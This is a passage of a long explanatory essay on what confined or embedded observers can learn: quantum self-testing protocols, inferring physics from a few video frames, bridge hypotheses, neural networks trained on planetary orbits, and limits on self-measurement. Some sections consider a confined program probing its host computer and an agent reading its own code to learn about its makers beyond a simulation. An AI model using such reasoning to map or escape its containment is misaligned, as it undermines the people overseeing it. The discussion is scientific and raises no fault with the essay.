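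Imperfect circuits, rather than too few rounds, kept the researchers from identifying the state more closely from the answers. The score was about 280 standard deviations above 75 per cent, so chance could not explain it. The researchers estimated a state fidelity of 83.9 per cent by assuming that they had two qubits and could trust their measuring equipment, so much of what they knew about their apparatus came from having built it.

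Storz and colleagues also trusted some of the test equipment, including the random number generators and the devices that recorded the signals. To establish that the circuits couldn't communicate, they measured distances and times and relied on relativity's limit on the speed of signals. A referee with only the list of answers could not have checked the equipment or these measurements.

### Replacing distance with a hard problem

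These methods don't work for a single device, because it receives all the questions. Šupić and Bowles point out that the device might just contain a preprogrammed classical computer. In 2018 Zvika Brakerski and colleagues, and separately Urmila Mahadev, showed how a verifier with an ordinary computer could test a single device by using cryptography instead of distance between devices. Their methods assume that the device can't solve a certain mathematical problem during the test.

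Metger and Vidick (2020) explain in *Self-testing of a single quantum device under computational assumptions* that the verifier sends the device a key describing two functions. Each possible output y comes from exactly one input x₀ to one function and one input x₁ to the other. The device can calculate either function easily, but can't feasibly find both x₀ and x₁ for the same output. The verifier can find both using secret information called a trapdoor.

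A quantum device can apply both functions to a superposition of all their inputs and then measure the output. This gives it some y and leaves it with a superposition of x₀ and x₁. It sends y to the verifier, which then makes one of two requests. One is for an input that produces y, and the device can answer by measuring the superposition directly, which yields either x₀ or x₁.

The other request is for information about how x₀ and x₁ differ. A different measurement gives the device a random selection of positions and tells it whether the two inputs differ in an odd or even number of those positions. For example, 0110 and 1100 differ in their first and third digits, so if the selection consists of the first two positions, the correct answer is "odd". The verifier can check the answer with the trapdoor.

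The device can satisfy either request, but doing so destroys the superposition it would need for the other. Moore's four-state machine had a similar property, which disappeared if the experimenter had several copies in the same state. A classical program can always be copied, so someone could save its memory just after it sends y, make one request, restore the memory and make the other. If the program answered both reliably, this would produce an input and a fact about how that input differs from its partner. The cryptographic assumption is that no efficient machine can produce both much more often than by guessing. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a quantum device can answer either request reliably without violating the assumption.

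This also limits how often a classical program can succeed. If a program satisfies one request with probability p and the other with probability q, the copying trick satisfies both with probability at least p + q − 1. By assumption, that probability can't be much more than ½, so the average of p and q can't be much more than 75 per cent. A program can reach 75 per cent by choosing an input, calculating y from it, and guessing "odd" or "even" when necessary. An ideal quantum device would satisfy practically every request.

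The assumption is usually based on Learning with Errors, the problem of recovering a list of secret numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. Without the errors, the equations could be solved with school algebra. Cryptographers believe the errors make the problem hard even for quantum computers, but nobody has proved this.

Metger and Vidick extend the method to identify an entangled pair of qubits inside one device. The verifier secretly chooses how the device will prepare each qubit, then tells it to perform an operation that entangles them for some choices and not for others. Because the device can't distinguish these choices, it can't behave correctly only when a deviation would be detected. If it passes with probability 1 − ε, its state must be close to the ideal entangled pair, with an error that shrinks as some fixed power of ε. This bound is harder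 to turn into a percentage than Kaniewski's formula.

Mahadev's protocol can verify the result of an entire quantum computation, but all it shows about the device is that its answers are consistent with measurements on some quantum state. Metger and Vidick stress that this doesn't prove the device ever prepared that state.

### Detection is cheaper than identification

*Simpler Proofs of Quantumness* (Brakerski, Koppula and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of showing merely that a device is quantum. The first is to ask it to factor a large number, which seemed technologically out of reach. A device could more easily produce samples from a distribution that classical computers can't sample efficiently, but every known way of checking them took exponential time. Interactive tests with a trapdoor are easy to check, and they are harder for the device than sampling but easier than factoring.

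*Interactive Protocols for Classically-Verifiable Quantum Advantage* (2021) reports such tests on a chain of 15 trapped ions. The device has to measure some ions, report y and keep the others in superposition until the verifier's next request. Light scattered from the measured ions can destroy that superposition, so the researchers split the chain and moved the ions apart before measuring. *Experimental Implementation of an Efficient Test of Quantumness* (2022) describes a test, also with trapped ions, that uses a cryptographic hash function to avoid this exchange of messages.

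The 15-ion experiment shows that the hardware can carry out the protocol, but the answers alone don't rule out a classical computer. A laptop can easily simulate fifteen qubits, which have only 32,768 combinations of zeros and ones. A convincing test would need a problem too large for any classical computer that might be inside the device.

*Computational Bell Inequalities* (2025) discusses "compiled" games, in which a single device plays the part of both boxes in turn while cryptography hides the first question from it. *Randomness Certification from Statistically Hiding Commitments* (2026) argues that an existing single-device experiment also demonstrated a way to certify random numbers, again under a computational assumption.

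*On the Cryptographic Structure Required for Verifying Qubits* (2026) distinguishes showing that a device is quantum from showing that it contains a qubit. Ordinary hash functions, which have no special mathematical structure, are believed to be enough to show that a device is quantum. The known tests for a qubit all rely on problems with more structure, such as those that provide a trapdoor. Testing for a qubit may therefore require stronger assumptions, as well as a better device, than testing whether a device is quantum.

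### When one computer runs both boxes

Suppose a confined program plays the CHSH game with two boxes on its interface and finds that they win 85.4 per cent of the time. If one hidden computer might be running both boxes, the program can't conclude that they share an entangled state, because the two communicating computers described above would give the same answers. It could try to repeat the Zurich experiment, which used distance and timing to exclude communication. But a program run by the same hidden computer couldn't trust the result, and neither could physicists in a simulated universe. The computer could pause them while it coordinated the boxes, and it would supply every clock and distance reading they took.

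The score still rules out two classical boxes that each know only their own question. The program can therefore conclude that the boxes are entangled, that something connects them, or that they had information about the questions in advance. The last possibility is serious because the computer running the program may be able to predict its "random" questions.

A one-device test seems more suitable, since it's designed for a single machine that gives all the answers. But the verifier has to keep the trapdoor secret, and if the verifier is a program, the computer running it can read the trapdoor from the program's memory. The computer could then satisfy both requests with classical calculations. It could also pause the program long enough to solve the underlying problem by brute force. Metger and Vidick assume only that the device can't solve the problem during the test, and a program without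 an outside clock can't tell how long the test really lasted.

A program on its own trusted processor, connected by a cable to an unknown device, would be in a much better position because it could keep the trapdoor private and limit the time for each reply. If the device passed a large enough test, the program could reasonably infer that the device was quantum. The program would learn very little from a failure, because a quantum computer can also run a classical program.

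## Physical law inferred from a few frames of video

The tests of quantum devices work because the experimenter already knows quantum mechanics. An agent that started with no knowledge of physics would have to infer physical laws from its observations. Some people think a sufficiently intelligent agent could do this with very little data. The best-known statement of this view is the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and reasoning.

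### The message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. One night, stars begin to become either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, one star every second. People record the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after about seven weeks, when people have recorded 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

The bits fall into groups of 32, and from bit 16,385 the message roughly repeats itself. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, the analysts arrange the groups in rows of 512. This gives a grid of 256 rows, where neighbouring groups resemble each other. After years of work, two theories survive. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. To guard against theories that merely fit the data,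 researchers show new students only the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224.

Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits discredit the automata, and the grid shows that the objects have moved slightly. A third grid, after another ten years, gives information about their accelerations. The fourth adds little, and later grids look much as expected. People eventually work out most of the physics of the senders' universe and become reasonably certain that their own is a simulation running on a computer there.

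Yudkowsky decided both what the bits meant and what people made of them, so the story isn't evidence that such an inference would succeed. He uses it to introduce a claim about our own world, that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might think Newton's mechanics more likely, but relativity would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that it might guess relativity from one frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

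Yudkowsky therefore claims only that the reasoner would be considering relativity after three frames, not that the frames would establish it or even make it the most likely theory.

### Weighing every possible law

The argument relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The reasoner considers every computer program that could have produced its data. Before seeing any data, it gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. It then multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to the observed data, so a program that ruled out those data ends up with a weight of zero.

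This favours physical laws, which can be short. The reasoner also doesn't have to see curved space to think of it. Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved space before Einstein used it.

Yudkowsky accepts that a reasoner can't expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose programs with 90 per cent of the weight predict a 0 and the rest predict a 1. Seeing a 1 would eliminate 90 per cent of the weight, but the reasoner expects that only a tenth of the time. On average, the bit eliminates 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. The average reaches half only when the weight is evenly split between the two predictions.

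Each perfectly informative bit halves the number of candidate laws. If the true law takes 100 bits to write down, it is one of fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of that length or shorter, so 101 such bits could single it out. One webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with a byte each for red, green and blue, contains about 7.4 million bits.

But a bit is informative only if the remaining programs disagree about it. Suppose law A takes 100 bits to specify and law B takes 130. A starts out 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as probable as B. If B correctly predicts 30 bits that are fair coin tosses under A, the two become equally probable, and after ten more such bits B is 1,024 times as probable as A. If A and B predict the same pictures, A will still be about a billion times as probable as B after a million frames. Similarly, no sequence of tosses could change the odds for the agent that favoured copper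 over silver coins.

Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true of a reasoner that literally uses Solomonoff induction, because it gives every computable theory some weight from the start and so is already considering relativity before the first frame. The claim is interesting only if relativity gets a substantial share of the probability, or if the reasoner has limited time and must choose which theories to examine. Any real machine has to choose in this way, since no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly.

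The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters a program's length by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference matters little after enough informative data, but with three frames it could determine which theory ranks first.

### What three frames contain

The most detailed reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. titotal takes the claim to mean that Newton's law of gravity would be near the top of the reasoner's list of hypotheses after three frames, and that relativity would have a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. titotal mentions the weaker reading, in which the reasoner happens to invent the equations while playing with mathematics, but thinks the important question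 is whether it could use what it had learned from the frames.

titotal grants that the reasoner can decode the pictures. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre move further than those near its edge. Some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions.

A third frame makes it possible to measure acceleration. If the apple has fallen distances y₀, y₁ and y₂ in three frames taken Δt apart, its acceleration a satisfies

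y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀ = a(Δt)².

At 30 frames a second, Earth's gravity makes the left-hand side 10.9 millimetres. If each pixel covers a millimetre of the scene, that is an easily visible 11 pixels or so. But the agent gets only this one number, in pixels per frame squared, and doesn't know how many millimetres a pixel covers or how much time passes between frames. It needs a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration is constant. After that, titotal argues, each new frame adds less than the one before.

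Many laws fit this number. titotal suggests that the ground might exert a constant force on everything, that objects might accelerate downwards unless something stops them, or that the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. The force might also depend on an unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it, with its centre millions of times further away. The agent could think of this, but the other theories require fewer details.

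Two apples in the picture would not help, because their attraction to each other is too weak to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each one 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of a nanometre, apparently by forgetting to divide the force by the mass, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze would push an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

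The agent also couldn't tell that gravity weakens with the square of distance. An apple one metre higher is further from the centre of the Earth, so it falls more slowly by about three parts in ten million. This would reduce the 10.9 millimetres by 3.4 nanometres. With an inverse-cube law the reduction would be 5.1 nanometres, and with a constant force it would be zero.

Relativity's corrections are even smaller. At the Earth's surface they are at most about GM/(rc²), or 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, of Newton's prediction, where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The apple falls 2.2 centimetres in three frames, so the correction is at most about 15 picometres, which is smaller than an atom and 65 million times smaller than a pixel.

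An agent can measure position more finely than one pixel by using the brightness of the pixels along the apple's edge. With 256 brightness levels and about 250 edge pixels to average over, it might gain a factor of 4,000 in precision, but the picture would still be about 16,000 times too coarse to show such a correction. The agent would also need to know the strength of gravity before it could notice the correction, and it is estimating that strength from the same three frames.

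Astronomers found differences between the two theories by observing much more distant objects. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, an early estimate), and the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Even if the webcam had been pointing at an eclipse, with 640 pixels covering 60 degrees, that shift would be about 1/190 of a pixel.

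titotal illustrates the essay with a picture of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that produced them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An agent that deduced either law from these pictures would have been wrong about the program that drew them, though perhaps right about the world in which someone wrote it.

### Other routes to relativity

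These calculations show that the apple's fall can't provide evidence for or against relativity over Newton's theory, so the ranking depends entirely on the prior weights. Newton's law looks much simpler to most people and is far easier to calculate with, but Solomonoff induction weights a law by its length, not by how long it takes to run. Einstein's equation is short if one already has the mathematics of curved spaces. Someone who counts that mathematics as part of the theory will get a different answer, and neither side has calculated the lengths in bits.

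The spaceship on titotal's list could even support Yudkowsky's claim. Einstein's path to general relativity began with the observation that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone in a closed room. If the agent saw objects of different masses fall together, it might wonder why. Relativity offers an explanation, since all of them follow the same curved spacetime, whereas Newton's theory has to assume that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. But the agent has seen only one apple and can't weigh it, and the rule that everything here accelerates equally is simpler than either theory.

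A better argument uses the apple's existence instead of its motion. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines a reasoner with infinite computing power that simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for those that contain its data. Newton's law of gravity doesn't produce apples, which require chemistry and therefore quantum mechanics. A webcam also requires people to build it. A set of laws that produces all this is more credible than a law of falling that has to assume the apple. The reasoner might then infer general relativity because it fits the rest of physics. Einstein had already developed special relativity from the behaviour of light, and it is hard to combine special relativity with gravity except through general relativity.

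This seems to be the best case for the claim, but it relies much more on computing power than on the three frames. No physical machine could keep simulating universes until one produced a webcam. titotal also objects that a simulation can contain apples whatever its laws are. If the agent might be in a simulation, it can't assume that the apple grew from chemistry, and simulators who wanted only a falling apple would have no reason to program relativity.

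### Decoding a single picture

An agent could infer much of a picture's layout from one frame. Suppose it receives a 640-by-480 picture as 921,600 bytes, without any explanation. It can compare each byte with the one k places later, for many values of k. The average difference is unusually small when k is 3, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and again when k is 1,920, the length of a row in bytes. The agent can therefore infer that there are three channels and 640 pixels in a row. It can't infer which side is the left, since a mirror image would give the same averages. The method would fail on most real picture files, because they are compressed.

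The agent could then try to generate the picture with a short program. A program that places a sphere and a light in three-dimensional space needs only elementary geometry, and it would explain the shading on an apple better than a flat red disc would. Coloured fringes near the edges might suggest that the lens bends the light in the three colour channels by different amounts. Drops of water on the apple would also show refraction.

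Inferring the physics of light would be much harder. Each color channel adds up light over a broad range of wavelengths, so the agent gets three totals per pixel instead of a spectrum, and many different spectra produce the same three totals. The dark lines in sunlight that reveal which elements are in the Sun are far too narrow to show up. The agent might guess the formula for the light that hot objects emit, but as titotal points out, that formula depends on temperature, and the agent doesn't know what temperature is.

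A blogger tested people's ability to decode an unexplained file in *Contest: An Alien Message* (2022). In the scenario, a friend at NASA has sent the reader a binary file that might come from aliens. One early step was to plot the file with eight bytes per row, which showed that the first six bytes often repeated exactly in the next row. *Alien Message Contest Solution* reports that readers solved the puzzle in two days, though they had two weeks. The file contained floating-point numbers from a variant of a tag system, a simple set of rules that repeatedly removes items from one end of a list and adds items to the other.

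The readers recovered a law from unexplained data, which supports part of Yudkowsky's view. But they already knew how human-built computers store floating-point numbers, and the file recorded the system's output directly rather than through a camera whose existence they would have had to infer.

### The camera costs bits too

An agent with a webcam has to work out a bridge hypothesis, which states how the world produces the agent's observations. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) explains the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai that sees four patches of colour at a time. So far Cai has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta.

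Cai supposes that it is the black centre tile of a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the four colours show the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
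| Laws | Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, but some white tiles turn black and some black tiles turn white, depending on their neighbours | Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades |
| Next colours | CYCM | CMCM |

(The last row assumes that a grey tile next to two white ones turns both of them grey.)

A has the simpler bridge, and B has the simpler laws. The next observation will distinguish them, but until then Cai's choice depends on how it weighs the two kinds of simplicity. Bensinger warns against both extremes. An agent that allows any bridge, however complicated, could decide that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms each correspond to some complex experience. An agent that insists on the simplest bridge would conclude that the world is made of things shaped like its own sensations.

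For the falling apple, the bridge includes the lens, the three colour filters, the order of the bytes and the agent's location on a planet with apples. These details make a physical theory longer, but it can make up for the extra length by predicting the pixels better. Suppose it takes 2,000 bits to describe a red patch moving down a flat picture, and 5,500 to describe a solid apple, a light and a camera. The solid-apple theory starts out 2³⁵⁰⁰ times less probable. If it improves the prediction of each of the 921,600 colour values in a frame by 0.01 bits on average, it saves 9,216 bits in one frame and becomes 2⁵⁷¹⁶ times more probable than the patch theory. These figures are invented, but modelling the shading in a real picture could easily save this many bits.

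Relativity can't make up for its extra length in this way. It needs the same camera as Newton's theory, so the bridge is equally long for both, and it predicts the same pixels.

The total description might also be too long to infer from three frames. Defenders of the claim have guessed that the fundamental laws would fit in less than a kilobyte, while the bridge and the local details might take a megabyte. A megabyte is slightly more than one uncompressed frame, and most of the third frame repeats the first two. On these guesses, the agent would need about a thousand times as many bits to locate itself in the world as to describe the world's laws. Since Solomonoff induction counts all bits equally, it might well assign a higher probability to a more complicated law with a simpler bridge, as in Hypothesis A.

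### The agent's own code

If an agent can read its own source code, it has evidence besides the video. Code that reads a picture in groups of three bytes and rows of 640 pixels would give the agent part of the mapping from its input to the world, which it would otherwise have to infer. The code might also reveal how its makers divide up problems, what mistakes they make and how much memory they have available. Even if the agent lived in an artificial world with very simple laws, the code would be evidence about a more complicated world outside.

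Bensinger counts such information as part of an agent's data. An agent that senses how much memory it is using knows that the universe contains a machine with at least that much memory. He suggests that a person who longs for children could infer from that desire alone that they might have evolved.

An agent can run on code without being able to read it. People think with their brains, but they learned about neurons only through dissection and microscopes. An agent without access to its code could still observe its own behaviour, but many different programs could produce that behaviour, and the agent faces further limits because it is part of what it studies. Even an agent that could read its code would learn more about the layer the code was written for than about anything beneath it. The instructions might show which processor the makers expected, but an emulator could be running them,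 and the agent couldn't infer anything about gravity from a processor's instruction set.

Comments in the code might mention gravity. An agent that learned about relativity from a comment, or from training on human writing, would be using physics its makers already knew, so it wouldn't test what can be inferred from video of an apple.

### A network that predicts planets

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a real learning system discovers Newton's law when it has far more than three frames. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on simulated orbits, with the sole task of predicting what came next. They generated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of a week or six months. The network had 109 million parameters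 and trained on 20 billion tokens, the units in which it read the positions.

It did this with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it hadn't seen. R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics by studying how it adapted to new tasks. They trained copies of it a little further on quantities that depend on the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies. If the network already represented these properties, it should have generalised correctly from a few examples. Instead, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

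They then trained the network to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points, but its predictions elsewhere were poor. For a larger set of solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find which law its predictions followed. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

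A lack of information in the orbits doesn't explain the failure. A planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could work out that mass, or the full force, from the path alone. But in the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the planet's mass didn't matter, and in the test with formulas, they included two correct forces from each orbit in the extra training. They also trained a network on 10 million pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion of both bodies does reveal the masses. Its formula, m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

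Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on rules of thumb for particular tasks. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When these networks reconstructed the board from a list of moves, they often misplaced pieces, yet the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The networks had learned enough to predict one move ahead, but the ε-transducer would retain more, since two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later.

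Shusterman's website classifier had also predicted well by a mechanism its designers misunderstood, but here the data gave little reason to prefer Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues left out the forces between planets, so each planet moved in an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had described before Newton was born. A network could predict every position by continuing the ellipses, without representing a force. That shortcut would have been less accurate if the planets in the data had disturbed one another.

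### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the network had failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so before training the network had no indication that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned the order of the bins, with an R² of about 0.86, and that a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points in its internal representation. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances on which the force depends.

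They therefore trained new networks on positions given as ordinary numbers. Small errors then accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely solved this, because the networks learned to correct for errors in their inputs.

The networks still didn't learn Newton's law when they were given 100 past positions. Liu and colleagues tested which quantities they could calculate from a network's internal activity with a linear formula. They recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only with an R² of about 0.9. When they gave a network only the last two positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

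The equation for the falling apple explains why. Rearranged for a planet, it gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration itself, and in these simulations only gravity causes acceleration. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. It also makes better long-range predictions, because an error in one position matters less when there are 99 others. If Liu and colleagues had chosen the network with the most accurate predictions, they would have chosen one that fits ellipses, as Kepler did.

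Their result shows that a general-purpose network can represent Newtonian forces without anyone programming the force law into it. But the researchers chose two positions because they knew Newton's law relates acceleration to position, so they supplied an important part of the answer. They also acknowledge that they had to know what to look for inside the network, whose output never included an explicit law.

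The simulations were also simpler than Vafa's. Every sun had the same mass, so the planet's acceleration depended only on its position. In Vafa's data, the heaviest suns had ten times the mass of the lightest. A network given only two positions from that data couldn't have distinguished a heavy sun from a light one. It would have needed at least a third position to measure how sharply the planet's path was bending.

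## An observer made of the same particles it measures

The networks that learned planetary orbits received the planets' positions as numbers, which didn't affect the planets. A physical observer, by contrast, stores its records in its own matter, such as the position of a pointer or the charge in a memory cell, and it can acquire a record only by interacting with the thing it observes. The program that timed its file reads could limit its disturbance of the cache by probing sparingly. Physicists have studied a universe simple enough to prove theorems about, to find out whether some limits remain however careful the observer is.

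### Recording a position

Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024) introduced this universe, which they call nomic toy theory, in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*. It consists of classical particles, each of which always has a definite position and momentum (mass times velocity). Its laws are deterministic and involve no quantum effects. An observer is another collection of these particles. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) worked out what many different kinds of observer could learn there in *The View from Within*.

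An observer's manifest variable is the part of its state that holds its record. In the simplest case, this consists of the positions of its particles, which act like pointers on dials, but not their momenta. The ready state is what the observer can assume about a pointer before using it, such as that it starts at zero.

Suppose an observer uses one pointer to record the position of one particle, the object. Fankhauser and colleagues give an interaction that does this:

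| | Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's position | q | q | 3 → 3 |
| Object's momentum | p | p − P | 7 → 5 |
| Pointer's position | Q | Q + q | 0 → 3 |
| Pointer's momentum | P | P | 2 → 2 |

The pointer started at 0 and is now at 3, so the observer knows that the object was at position 3 and is still there. But the interaction has changed the object's momentum by an amount equal to the pointer's momentum, which the observer can't read. If the observer knew that the pointer's momentum was 2, it could correct for the change.

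The observer could try to measure the pointer's momentum beforehand with a second pointer. That would reveal that the momentum was 2, but it would also shift the first pointer's position by the second pointer's unknown momentum. If that was 6, the first pointer would start at 6 and end at 9, and the observer, not knowing the starting position, could no longer work out that the object was at 3. A third pointer could measure the second's momentum, but it would shift the second's position by its own unknown momentum.

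The observer can still learn the object's complete state at a moment between two measurements. After recording the position as 3, it can use a fresh pointer to record the momentum, which is now 5. The first measurement changed the momentum from 7 to 5, and the second changed the position, so the two records describe neither the object's original state nor its current one.

### Why half

A better-designed interaction wouldn't avoid the disturbance, because the laws of the toy universe never change a quantity from classical mechanics called the Poisson bracket. Take two properties f and g that are weighted sums of positions and momenta. For each particle, one multiplies the weight of its position in f by the weight of its momentum in g, then subtracts the product of its momentum's weight in f and its position's weight in g. The bracket {f, g} is the sum of these results over all particles.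 The bracket of a particle's position and its own momentum is therefore 1, while the bracket of two positions, or of any properties of different particles, is 0.

After the measurement, the pointer's position is Q + q and the object's momentum is p − P. These belong to different particles, so their bracket must be 0, and it is:

{Q + q, p − P} = {q, p} − {Q, P} = 1 − 1 = 0.

Without the disturbance, the object's momentum would still be p and the bracket would be 1, which the laws don't allow.

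The same reasoning shows why the observer can't record both q and p with two pointers. The pointers would have to end at positions q + A and p + B, where A and B depend on how the pointers started. The bracket of two positions is 0, so {A, B} must be −1 to cancel {q, p}. The observer knows only the pointers' starting positions in advance, so it can subtract both A and B from its readings only if they depend on those positions alone. But then {A, B} would be 0. At least one reading must therefore include an unknown momentum, which makes that reading useless.

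Fankhauser and colleagues prove that such an observer can measure a set of properties together if and only if the bracket of every pair is zero. They call such a set a Poisson variable. An object of n particles has 2n independent positions and momenta, and at most n independent properties can meet this condition, so the observer can learn at most half. With two particles, for example, it could learn both positions, both momenta, or the difference between the positions together with the sum of the momenta.

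In 2004 Robert Spekkens built a toy theory that imitates much of quantum mechanics by postulating a limit on what an observer can learn, called the knowledge-balance principle. In nomic toy theory, the limit follows instead from the laws and from what the observer is made of. It is an epistemic horizon, meaning that it arises because the observer is itself a physical part of the world.

### Past, future and both at once

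Gonda and colleagues then varied the assumptions. They considered observers that can read only their positions and observers that can read their own complete state. They also varied what the observer knows about its pointers beforehand, and distinguished three kinds of learning. Retrodiction is learning the object's state before the interaction, and prediction is learning its state afterwards. A repeatable measurement reveals something about the earlier state that remains true, so a second observer who immediately repeats it gets the same result. The table gives the most an observer can learn about an object:

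| Observer can read | Known about pointers beforehand | Retrodiction | Prediction | Repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its positions | Nothing | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Its positions | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Its positions | Everything | All | All | All |
| Its complete state | Nothing | All | Nothing | Nothing |
| Its complete state | Half | All | All | Half |
| Its complete state | Everything | All | All | All |

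Retrodiction is easier than prediction because the information about the object needs to exist in only one place after the measurement. An interaction can swap the states of the object and the pointer. The pointer then has the object's old position and momentum, and an observer that can read both knows exactly what state the object was in. But the object now has the pointer's old state, so an observer that knew nothing about that state knows nothing about the object's present one.

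To predict a property of an object, the observer must have a record that matches the property while the object has it. Counting the possible states shows why this is impossible without prior information. Gonda and colleagues also allow a version of the universe in which each position and momentum can only be 0, 1 or 2. A particle then has nine possible states, and an object and a pointer together have 81. If all 81 are possible at the start, a reversible law takes them to 81 different states, so all 81 are also possible at the end. Every pointer reading can therefore occur with every state of the object, so the observer can't use the reading to predict anything about the object.

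An observer that can read its complete state needs only half the information about its pointers to predict perfectly, because it can replace the object with one of its own particles. Suppose it knows that two of its particles start at position 0. It puts the first in the object's place and uses the second to measure the first one's momentum. If the first has momentum 4 and the second has momentum 6, the second moves to position 4 and the first is pushed to position 6. The observer then reads the second particle's position and momentum, 4 and 6, which equal the new object's momentum and position. Gonda and colleagues show that an observer of this kind can find out exactly which state it has prepared but can't choose that state in advance.

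If the observer has also kept the old object as part of itself, it can read that object's original state. It then knows both the past and the future, but anyone who repeated the measurement would get a different result, because the new object is unrelated to the old one.

Requiring the measurement to be repeatable rules out this trick and restores the limit of half. Suppose an observer could repeatably learn both q and p. After the interaction, the object's position would still have to be q, and some record in the observer would have to contain p. Both could also include known starting positions of the pointers, but these don't affect the argument. The object's position and the record belong to different particles, so their Poisson bracket should be 0, but {q, p} is 1. The observer can't resolve this conflict by reading its own momentum, because the conflict is between a record and the object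 rather than between two records. The abstract of *The View from Within* gives the limit of half for such an observer without mentioning repeatability, but the theorem requires it.

The limit disappears if the observer knows its pointers' complete starting state, so it matters where ready states come from. No process in the toy universe can create one, since its laws never reduce the range of possible states. In their first paper, the researchers argued that an observer could look at its own pointer and go ahead only if it was at zero. They now reject this argument, partly because making the interaction depend on the pointer's reading can violate the rule about brackets. They suggest that ready states might come from a universe that began orderly, as living things on Earth depend on sunlight. The observer would then have to assume that its pointers were ready, and everything it learned would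 depend on that assumption.

### A system that contains its observer

The toy observer measures something outside itself, but an observer can also be part of the system it measures. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that properly contains it. His proof holds whether the laws are classical or quantum, deterministic or random.

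An observer is properly contained in a system if the system also includes something else. At least two states of the whole system therefore include the same observer state. Because the observer's conclusions depend on its own state, it would have to reach the same conclusion in both cases. For example, if position and momentum can each take three values, a one-particle observer and a one-particle object have 81 joint states, but the observer has only nine states with which to represent them.

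This rules out a measurement that works for every state, but it doesn't rule out knowing a particular state. The observer that put one of its own particles in the object's place could read its own state and infer the object's, so it knew their joint state exactly. This was possible because the ready states had already excluded 72 of the 81 possibilities.

Svozil, who discussed Moore's boxes as models of quantum measurement, distinguishes between external and intrinsic observers. An external observer stands outside a system and can in principle record its complete state without affecting it. An intrinsic observer is part of the system and can use only the processes available there. In the toy universe, an external observer can see that the object's momentum fell by exactly 2 because the pointer's momentum was 2, but the intrinsic observer could not have predicted the size of the change. A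 programmer who pauses a program and inspects its memory is nearly an external observer of the program, but is still an intrinsic observer of the physical world.

### Asking a device about its own answer

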